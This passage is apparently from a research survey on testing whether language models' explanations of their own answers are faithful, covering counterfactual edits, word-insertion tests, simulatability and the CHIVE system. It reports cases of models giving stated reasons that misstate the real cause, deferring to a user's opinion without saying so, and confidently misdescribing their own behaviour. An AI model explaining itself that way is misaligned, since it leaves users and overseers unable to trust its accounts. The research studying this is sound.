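ESMP compares the edit with what people would rely on, and a model may rely on something else, so a high ESMP is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. The film-review classifier that Ross and colleagues studied apparently used numerical ratings such as "8/10". If annotators had marked only the reviewer's opinions, an edit that changed just the rating would score zero, even though it correctly showed what the classifier used.

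### Do the three studies disagree?

The studies disagree less about model size than they seem to. Kalyvas and colleagues found that size matters most, while Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its results. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tend to produce valid edits more often. But in their results with the basic prompt, the larger model in each family produced valid edits more often in 12 of 18 comparisons, less often in 5 and equally often in 1.

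The range of models tested explains much of the remaining difference. Kalyvas and colleagues compared sizes within a family and included models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, which often failed. Mayne and colleagues compared models from different developers, the smallest with 27 billion parameters. Greater size seems to help until a model can do the task and follow the instructions, but it doesn't seem to help the model identify exactly where its own decision boundary lies.

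The two studies measured minimality differently. Kalyvas and colleagues report that the edits stayed close to the original text and take this as support for minimality, although they don't claim that no smaller edit would have worked. Mayne and colleagues measured whether one would have. Both groups asked for minimal edits, but validity fell sharply only on the tables.

The tasks probably explain this. A single edit to an English sentence can move it far across the model's decision boundary. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, a model changes "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Any competent classifier would change its answer after that edit, and changing two of the three phrases might have been enough. A model can make such an edit without any information about where its boundary lies. With a table, the model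 has to choose a number, and its answer stays the same if that number falls just short of the boundary.

The maths problems fit the same pattern. Their edits were small, but they had to produce one exact answer, and hardly any did.

The income tasks are more closely comparable, because Mayne and colleagues based theirs on the census questions that Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used. When it wasn't asked for a minimal change, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model produced valid edits 89% of the time on the two-feature table, but 34% of the time on the fuller descriptions. The valid edits to those descriptions changed only 12% of the text. A person's age and education are a smaller part of the longer description, so changing them may not outweigh the rest. But the prompts differed too, so this explanation is only a guess.

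### Self-knowledge or knowledge of the task?

Even a valid edit may show only that the model understands the subject. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy*, MedGemma, a medical language model, calculates a dose of the blood thinner heparin. For a patient who weighs 50 kg, the answer is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. Asked for a change that would make the answer 3,000, the model doubled the patient's weight to 100 kg, and it did answer 3,000 when given the edited question. The edit is valid, but anyone who knows the formula could have written it without knowing anything about MedGemma.

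In their basic prompt, Kalyvas and colleagues asked models for an edit that would make "the classifier" give the other label, without mentioning self-explanation or that the classifier was the model itself. The edits still reversed the models' own answers 62% of the time, compared with 65% when the conversation included the model's own prediction. Much of this success therefore seems to come from knowledge of what positive and negative reviews look like.

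A control can separate self-knowledge from knowledge that another model could also have. A tester can give a second model the same inputs, the first model's answers and the same target answers, and ask it to write the edits. The tester then runs the first model on both sets of edited inputs, using a new context window for each input. If the second model's edits produce the target answers just as often, the first model's success is no evidence of self-knowledge.

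The comparison has to run in both directions, because one model may simply be the better writer. Let $v_{AB}$ be the validity of edits that model A writes for model B. The average own-model advantage is

$$\frac{(v_{AA} - v_{BA}) + (v_{BB} - v_{AB})}{2}.$$

Suppose model A's edits work on A 80% of the time and on model B 75% of the time, while B's edits work on A 70% of the time and on B 65% of the time. A explains both models better than B does, by 10 percentage points in each case, so the own-model advantage is zero.

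The test needs cases in which the two models behave differently. If both would call a review negative and the edited version positive, the edit can't show which model's behavior its writer knew about. Fully enumerated tables suit this test because a tester can select rows where the nearest valid edit for GPT-4.1 would not change o3's answer. The tester can then check whether GPT-4.1 finds that edit more often than o3 does when both are asked to explain GPT-4.1's answer.

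Zeng and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a related task, in which trained models predicted how often a given edit would change an answer. They scored each model by its improvement over a constant guess. Qwen3-8B scored 0.129 when predicting itself, while GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.067 when predicting Qwen. GPT-OSS scored 0.125 when predicting itself, while Qwen scored 0.085 when predicting GPT-OSS. Models in this pair therefore did better on themselves by about 0.05 on average. But Qwen predicted Llama-3.1-8B better than Llama predicted itself. Zeng and colleagues therefore found no consistent advantage for self-prediction, and they warn that the gains from training may not come from special access to a model's own workings.

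Even a consistent advantage would have more than one possible explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict it. The researchers attributed this to privileged access. Another group replied that models generally predict similar models better, and that every model is most similar to itself. After controlling for similarity, they found no further advantage. A careful control should therefore include a close relative of the explained model, such as a version with slightly different training. If the relative's edits work equally well, similarity is enough to explain the result. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues train models to predict how edits affect their own behaviour. They use the word "self-explanation"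 without implying introspection.

The refused applicant doesn't need the model to have self-knowledge, as long as someone tests its answers. "Debt 20" reverses the refusal and "debt 32" doesn't, so the bank can find the boundary between them by repeatedly halving the interval, as with the original network. It must try each value in a fresh context window.

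## Does the explanation predict what the network does on other inputs?

Suppose the refused applicant, who earns 40 and owes 36, gets the answer "debt 30" from the bank's original network. He concludes that income has to exceed debt by 10 thousand. He predicts that the bank will refuse a friend who earns 60 and owes 52, and he is right, because $d = 8$ and her score is −2. He also predicts a refusal for another friend, who earns 50 and owes 55, but $d = -5$, the score is 20, and the bank approves the loan.

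The counterfactual "Debt 30" is true of the network, and both predictions were reasonable. But the applicant still misunderstands how the bank decides, because he can't tell from one counterfactual that it also approves people who owe more than they earn.

Language models often explain their outputs by giving reasons instead of a changed input, and reasons are harder to check. "I refused because the debt is too high" doesn't specify the output for any given applicant, but it implies that the debt affected the decision, and a tester can check that by editing inputs.

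### Does the explanation mention what changed the answer?

Testers rarely know what led a model to its answer. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, get around this by inserting a word or short phrase into the input. If the model's answer changes, the insertion must have mattered, so they count the model's new explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the insertion.

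In one of their tasks, the model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence described a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the second was "A tall person in a suit". The model correctly answered "neither", because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is reasonable because the man's suit is black. But it gave the explanation "A man is not a tall person", with no mention of the colour.

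They trained T5-base, a small language model, to answer and explain in four ways. They tried inserting both random words and text from a purpose-built editor. The table gives the range across the four versions.

| Task | Inputs where an insertion changed the answer | Of these, explanation didn't mention it | Unfaithful, share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
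| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| Spotting the absurd sentence (ComVE) | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The last column depends on how many attempts the tester makes, so it doesn't estimate how often the explanations are unfaithful. Atanasova and colleagues tried four candidates at each of four positions, and they note that more attempts could find more failures.

They also list some weaknesses of the test. An inserted word might change the answer by shifting the model's attention to another part of the input, so an explanation that leaves out the word could still be accurate. They suspect this is rare but didn't check. An explanation can also give one true reason without giving every reason. Some insertions barely make sense, such as "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes".

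*The Probabilities Also Matter* raises two further objections. A model that copied its whole input into every explanation would always mention the insertion, so it would get a perfect score without explaining anything. The test also counts a shift in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% as important, because it changes the most likely answer, but ignores a shift from 1% to 49%.

The paper's remedy is to measure how far each insertion moves the model's probabilities, and then correlate this with whether the explanation mentions the insertion. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of each answer before and after, the movement is the total variation distance,

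$$\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{y} \lvert P(y) - Q(y) \rvert.$$

A faithful explanation should mention insertions that moved the probabilities a lot and leave out those that didn't. The correlation between mentions and effects is 1 at best and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

A simpler version, from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), records only whether the answer changed. Suppose 40 of 100 insertions change a model's answer and 60 don't. Model A mentions 30 of the 40 and 15 of the 60, while model B mentions 30 of the 40 and 45 of the 60. Both leave out 10 of the 40 that mattered, so the original test gives both an unfaithfulness of 25%. But model B mentions three-quarters of the insertions whether they matter or not. The correlation is

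$$\frac{30 \times 45 - 10 \times 15}{\sqrt{40 \times 60 \times 45 \times 55}} \approx 0.49$$

for model A and 0 for model B.

The two kinds of score can rank explanations in opposite orders. *The Probabilities Also Matter* tested the largest Llama 2 model on three tasks. On multiple-choice questions from the ECQA dataset, the model's explanations left out only 24% of the insertions that changed the answer, the best result of the three tasks, but their correlation of 0.08 was the worst. These explanations tended to repeat much of the question. On sentence pairs, the explanations left out 29%, and the correlation was 0.41.

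Part of this difference may come from the style of the examples in the prompt. The model imitated 20 explanations written by people, and those for ECQA are long.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* found that the simpler correlation predicts most of the variation in the correlation that uses probabilities. Most of the improvement over the original test therefore seems to come from counting the insertions that had no effect. This helps testers who can see only a model's answers, not its probabilities.

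Neither correlation depends on how an explanation uses a word. In one example, inserting "joyous" before "horses" led Llama 2 to answer that the horses couldn't be scrawny, with the explanation "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." This counts as mentioning the inserted word, even though a horse can be both joyous and scrawny. An explanation that used only a synonym of "joyous" wouldn't count.

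### Turning the reason into a new input

A tester can also work out what an explanation implies for another input. Atanasova and colleagues did this in a second test. A model had explained its answer of "neither" by writing that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. The researchers turned this reason into a new pair, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", which should also get "neither". The model answered that the second sentence follows from the first. The researchers could build such pairs for 39% to 45% of the sentence-pair inputs, and the model's answer contradicted its explanation in roughly 17% to 24% of them.

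*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) keeps more of the original sentence and uses logic to derive the expected answer. Suppose a model's answer is that "The dog is barking at the girl" follows from a picture, and its explanation is that the dog is an animal. Then it should give the same answer for "The animal is barking at the girl". If its answer is that "A cat is barking at the girl" contradicts the picture, and its explanation is that a dog is not a cat, then replacing "cat" with "dog" should change the answer to "follows". When the original answer is "neither", the method makes two new sentences, one that should follow from the picture and one that should still get "neither".

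The rule for contradictions assumes that the explanation gives the whole reason. If the picture shows a dog running, "A cat is sleeping" is wrong in two ways. A model might explain that it rejects the sentence because a dog is not a cat, and then also reject "A dog is sleeping". The method would classify the explanation as unfaithful, but it may be true and incomplete.

Automatically rewriting the sentence causes other errors. Given "the boy is outside" and the explanation "A tire swing is usually installed outside", simple substitution produces "the boy is a tire swing". Sia and colleagues instead used a language model to rewrite the sentences, which worked better than fixed rules in most cases.

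To check the resulting score, Sia and colleagues had people write and label new sentences, then tested whether the score was higher when the model agreed with the people's labels. A randomly chosen case of agreement had a higher score than a randomly chosen case of disagreement with a probability of 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the type of answer and the variant of the score. Guessing would give 0.5, and two earlier measures gave 0.40 to 0.65. Sia and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours their own measure because they calculate both in much the same way. They also removed cases in which people's labels disagreed with the logic, and report negative results when they put those cases back.

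### How much does an observer learn?

Each of these tests checks for a particular failure. Simulatability, which is more general, measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the network's outputs on other inputs. The observer predicts each output without the explanation and then with it, and the gain is the difference in accuracy.

The observer predicts whether the bank will lend to four new applicants. Without an explanation, the observer knows only that the bank refused someone whose income exceeded his debt by 4 thousand, and guesses that anyone with a larger gap will get a loan. With an explanation, the observer assumes that the gap it states is the smallest one the bank accepts.

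| New applicant | Bank's decision | No explanation | "debt 20" | "debt 30" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 38 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Income 60, debt 52 | refuse | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Income 45, debt 30 | approve | approve | refuse | approve |
| Income 50, debt 55 | approve | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Correct predictions | | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

"Debt 30" has a gain of 25 percentage points. "Debt 20" is also valid but has no gain, because it corrects one prediction and makes another wrong. An observer who received both "debt 30" and "debt 41" could get all four predictions right.

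The gain also depends on who the new applicants are. "Debt 30" would allow perfect predictions if the tester used only people like the bank's past customers, none of whom owed more than they earned, but it would be nearly useless if most of the new applicants were in debt.

Mayne and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the most that any explanation could have added:

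$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

For "debt 30" this score is $0.25 / 0.5 = 50\%$. A score of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the observer.

Simulatability is an older idea than chatbots, but Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply it in this form to free-text explanations. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, an observer should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In a real example from the paper, GPT-4 answered that it's hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly isn't hard to find there.

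Chen and colleagues had language models write questions related to each explanation, then asked people what answer the explanation implied. Precision, the share of these implied answers that the model actually gave, was about 80% on yes-or-no questions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It did not correlate with how convincing people found an explanation, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more accurate.

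An explanation can be precise while implying very little, because precision counts only the questions to which the explanation implies an answer. On the yes-or-no task, the explanations implied an answer to only 59% of the questions from the best question-writing method. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure generality, which is higher when an explanation applies to more varied questions. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork".

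They didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without the explanation, so a precision of 80% could be a large improvement or none at all. In the loan example, accuracy is 50% both with the explanation "debt 20" and with no explanation.

### Why studies of the gain disagree

Mayne and colleagues did include the baseline. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, most of them about health, business or income. The cases in each pair differ in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Each of 18 models answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted that model's answer to the second case, with and without the explanation.

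Explanations improved predictions for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Across models, the normalised gain averaged 43% for predicting diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family had higher gains than smaller ones, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would let a car kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to do nothing and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

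Explanations seem to help people predict a model's answers less than they help other language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both on general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers. With explanations, the accuracy of a weaker language model rose by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15, but 28 human participants improved only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each condition, the margin of error on that difference would be about 5 points if the predictions were independent, so the study doesn't show that explanations made people more accurate. Their average confidence did rise substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

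The participants' comments suggest that they did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and struggled when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. Some dropped a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth asked three small models questions about passages of text. A language model then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table compares the gains across these studies. It also includes the gains Hase and Potts measured on two datasets before training began in their study of training.

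| Study | New inputs | Observer | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Similar cases from seven datasets | Five language models | 3.8 to 10.8 |
| Hong and Roth, general knowledge | Altered yes-or-no questions | Weaker language model | about 30 |
| Hong and Roth, general knowledge | Altered yes-or-no questions | Stronger language model | about 15 |
| Hong and Roth, general knowledge | Altered yes-or-no questions | 28 people | 2 |
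| Hong and Roth, passages | Another question on the passage | Language model | 3 to 4 for reasons given afterwards, 18 to 24 for step-by-step reasoning |
| Hase and Potts, before training | Related questions | Language model | 1.5 |

Differences between observers explain part of the disagreement. A stronger observer already predicts well without help, so an explanation can add less. Some of the weaker model's 30-point gain may also come from answering more often when given explanations, rather than from predicting better. Without explanations, its accuracy on one type of question was 40.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The language models, unlike the people, could decline to guess, and this probably counted against them.

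The choice of new inputs matters at least as much. An explanation that lists a patient's decisive features applies directly to a patient who differs in two features, but general-knowledge questions often require facts that the explanation doesn't contain. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. To predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer needs to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. In Hong and Roth's study of general knowledge, the change in people's accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending only on how the researchers made the new questions.

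An explanation can also improve predictions by giving information about the task instead of the model. In the study of passages, step-by-step reasoning by a Llama model improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but also those of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. The reasoning often included facts from the passage, which help predict any competent model's answers.

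Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. Models' own explanations were consistently better, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of self-knowledge. But the replacements still provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of it doesn't depend on which model wrote the explanation.

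Randomness in the explained model's answers also limits the gain. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that even an observer who knew the most likely answer to every question would achieve a normalised gain of only 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

### Rewarding explanations that help an observer

If a tester can measure simulatability, a developer can train for it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with the reasoning that models write before they answer:

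1. Make a pair of related questions and have the model answer both.
2. Give a second model the reasoning for one question, and ask it to predict the first model's answer to the other.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning until the prediction is right.
4. Train the model towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that didn't.

In one version, the two questions were identical except for a planted cue, such as a note saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The observer had to work out whether the cue had changed the answer. Hase and Potts scored the observer by the geometric mean of its accuracy on cues that had changed the answer and its accuracy on cues that hadn't. Training raised the score by about 35 points.

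In one example, a user asked whether it had been wrong for someone to eat her husband's last donut, and added that they thought it hadn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion in its reasoning and agreed with it, but gave as its reason that eating the donut was a minor matter, without saying that the opinion had influenced it. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before. It still deferred to the user, but an observer could now predict that it would have answered differently if the user hadn't given an opinion.

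The results were much weaker for more varied questions, which a language model had written by changing the subject or reversing the question. The observer's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of four datasets, the reasoning became more helpful, adding 2.4 and 3.0 points to the observer's accuracy, up from 1.5. On the other two, accuracy rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict without the reasoning. There was no improvement on a fifth dataset, MMLU, which is a broad test of knowledge.

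With planted cues, the model only has to learn to report one kind of influence, whereas its answers to the varied questions could depend on anything. Training helped much less after even a small change in the type of cue. It raised the score from 34% to 72% when the cue favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% when the cue counted against one. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between the planted cues and the varied questions. A high score on planted cues is therefore little evidence that a model's reasoning is faithful in general.

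### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues start from behaviour that arises by itself. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which they described in August 2026, finds surprising answers from language models and tests what caused them. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** Run the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
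2. **Screen.** An investigator, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. It writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which then stays fixed.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It runs 5 to 15 of these experiments to isolate the cause.
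4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user asked the model Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function with two parameters, "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

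Other edits narrowed down the cause. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma was wrong 57% of the time. Replacing only "max" with "a" reduced the errors to about 17%, so the effect depended mostly on having both names. Removing the rest of the program made no real difference. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters actually did still left the error rate at 73%.

Karvonen and colleagues score only predictions about single edits. They don't treat the investigator's written explanations as the truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each prediction is that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a prediction true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard those in between. With 30 responses to each prompt, the margin of error can be as large as 25 points,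 so discarding the results in between removes many of the doubtful cases. The false predictions are still plausible, because the investigator thought each edit was worth testing.

### Reading the model's activations didn't help

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, each with a label.

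An observer read the prompt and the model's response, then estimated the probability that each claim about Gemma was true. The table shows how often the observer would rate a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Observer | No tool | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
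| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the observers, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when they put back the claims they had filtered out for being vague, hard to reproduce or based on several changes at once.

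The tools usually picked up both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma had to look up information about a Twitch channel, but the user hadn't named one. It chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the observer wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

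These tools helped in earlier tests where researchers had trained a model to hide an unusual habit. Such habits show up in the activations as ideas unrelated to the conversation. The causes in CHIVE are ordinary parts of the prompt, so they don't stand out.

The test has limits. The observers could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows how accurate a perfect reader of activations could be. Anyone who can run the model can try the edit, so the results matter mainly as a warning about cases where no clean edit exists, such as determining whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

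### Models that predict themselves, and models that explain themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both models became about as good at ranking new claims as Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations. This held even for claims from a different source, an automated tool that puts models in difficult situations.

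The skill also carried over to planted hints, which weren't in the training data. In one test, users described a dispute and added their own opinion of who was at fault. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it correctly identified 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, and wrongly predicted a change in 9% of the others. The larger model got better at ranking the cases but still rarely predicted a change, so it identified only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

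This doesn't seem to be self-knowledge, because when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behavior just as well. That conflicts with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations, but the two studies used different tasks, and only Karvonen and colleagues trained the models.

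Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. Karvonen and colleagues asked each model why it had behaved as it did, then gave its explanation to five observers of different strengths. Before training, the explanations did not improve the observers' predictions. After training, they helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate than they would have been with the conversation alone. The trained models confidently described specific edits and their effects, but were often wrong.

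Mayne and colleagues found gains for all 18 of their models, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. A patient's record contains a short list of features, and an explanation can name the ones that mattered. CHIVE selects unusual behaviour in long, untidy conversations, where the cause may be something neither the model nor a reader would think to mention. CHIVE's observers also saw the model's full response before reading the explanation, while the observers in Mayne and colleagues' study saw only its answer, so an explanation could add more.

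One of CHIVE's cases shows that a plausible reason can differ from the actual cause. A user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. An observer who believed this would predict the same choice if the list were reordered. But when the investigator moved the show from first on the list to last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

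## How can we tell whether the tests themselves work?

Some of the earlier checks have definite answers. Running the network shows whether "debt 32" gets the applicant approved, and an exact solver shows whether "debt 41" is the smallest change that works. Broader claims, such as why a model made a decision, are harder to check. Suppose a language model's explanation for refusing a loan is that the debt was too high, and a test gives this explanation a faithfulness score of 0.7. There is usually nothing to compare the score with, because nobody knows the model's true reason. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore treats existing tests of a model's step-by-step reasoning only as proxies.

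We can check a test on cases where we know the true reason, as planted shortcuts let us do for image classifiers. Suppose two banks refuse the applicant who earns 40 thousand and owes 36 thousand. One uses the original loan network, so the true reason is "your income isn't 10 thousand above your debt". The other uses the income-only rule from the earlier test of generators, so the true reason is "you earn less than 50 thousand". A good test should score the true reason higher at each bank. If it scores the same explanation higher at both, its scores probably reflect the wording.

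### Same answer, different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built such pairs by editing language models. They edited one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital, then asked both whether Paris is the capital. Both copies should answer "no", but the explanation "Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful only to the first.

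They call a test's success rate on such pairs its causal diagnosticity. If $F$ is the score that the test gives an explanation of the edited model's answer, and there are $n$ pairs, it is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[F(\text{faithful}_i) > F(\text{unfaithful}_i)\bigr].$$

A test that picked one explanation from each pair at random would score 0.5.

In the main experiments, they edited the models by adding new facts to the prompt. They also supplied the explanations, because the models' own explanations often left out the edited fact. There were four tasks:

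- **Fact-checking.** Is Rihanna a singer? One copy treats her as a researcher and the other as a lawyer, so both answer "no".
- **Analogies.** Athens is to Greece as Paris is to which country? One copy can match capitals with countries. The other treats a different city as the French capital, so it can only match cities with countries. Both choose France.
- **Counting.** How many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits? The answer is two, and it stays two if an edit turns countertops into fruit and grapes into furniture.
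- **Multi-step questions.** Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar? The edits change the number of Khan's children from sixteen to seven or eleven, which is still more than Caesar's three.

Zaman and Srivastava graded seven tests. The previous section covered two of them, simulatability and the word-insertion test. Four more disrupt the model's step-by-step reasoning: Early Answering cuts it short, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, Adding Mistakes inserts an error, and Paraphrasing rewords it. Reasoning scores well if the disruption greatly changes the probability of the model's answer, except under Paraphrasing, where the probability should stay the same. The seventh test, CC-SHAP, measures how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two. The table gives each test's diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 7B, then for Gemma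 2 9B.

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word insertion | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| CC-SHAP, reasons given afterwards | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP, step-by-step reasoning | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
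| Early Answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |

Paraphrasing did best, scoring above 0.5 in all eight comparisons, but three of those results could easily be due to chance. No test clearly beat guessing on the multi-step questions. On fact-checking, Filler Tokens looked excellent with Qwen but much worse than guessing with Gemma.

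The formula counts a tie as a failure, so a score near zero doesn't mean that a test rates false explanations above true ones. Tests with only a few possible results usually give both explanations the same score. The word-insertion test probably always ties here because Zaman and Srivastava wrote the explanations in advance, so neither one mentions the inserted word.

Ties also affect the study's conclusion that graded scores are better than yes-or-no verdicts. On fact-checking with Qwen, Paraphrasing scored 0.561 in its graded form and 0.278 as a yes-or-no test. But if all the yes-or-no test's failures were ties, and each tie counted as half a success, it would score $0.278 + 0.722/2 = 0.639$. The published figures don't separate ties from wrong preferences, so the yes-or-no version could be better.

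### How reliable are the edits?

This method works only if the edits succeed. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the text of the faithful explanation than to that of the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies, probably because those edits contradicted very well-known facts. If a model still treats Paris as the capital after the edit, the explanation labelled "unfaithful" describes the model accurately, and a test that scores this explanation higher is wrongly penalized. CC-SHAP's very different scores for analogies, 0.32 with Qwen and 0.94 with Gemma, may therefore be due to the edits as much as to the test.

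The results also depend on how the researchers make the edits and who writes the explanations. When they changed Qwen's weights instead of its prompt, the score of Filler Tokens for fact-checking fell from 0.824 to 0.459. It fell to 0.475 when they kept the prompt edits but let Qwen write its own explanations. The researchers report that scores from the two editing methods are strongly correlated, at 0.91 for fact-checking, but most of this correlation comes from two tests that score near zero with either method. Across the other six rows of the table, the correlation is about −0.37.

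Even with the larger 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, Paraphrasing reached 0.936 for counting but only 0.396 for analogies. Anyone relying on one of these tests should therefore grade it on the model being studied and a similar task. Even then, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, the labels hold only for the task and intervention that produced them.

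### A model simple enough to read

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, had earlier obtained known answers without editing anything. They used logistic regression, a model whose weights directly show which features matter. They were grading explanations that list important features, and counterfactuals were their test. They changed only the listed features and looked for a small change that would alter the output. The score is

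$$C = \frac{\text{share of inputs whose output changed}}{\text{average distance of the changes}}.$$

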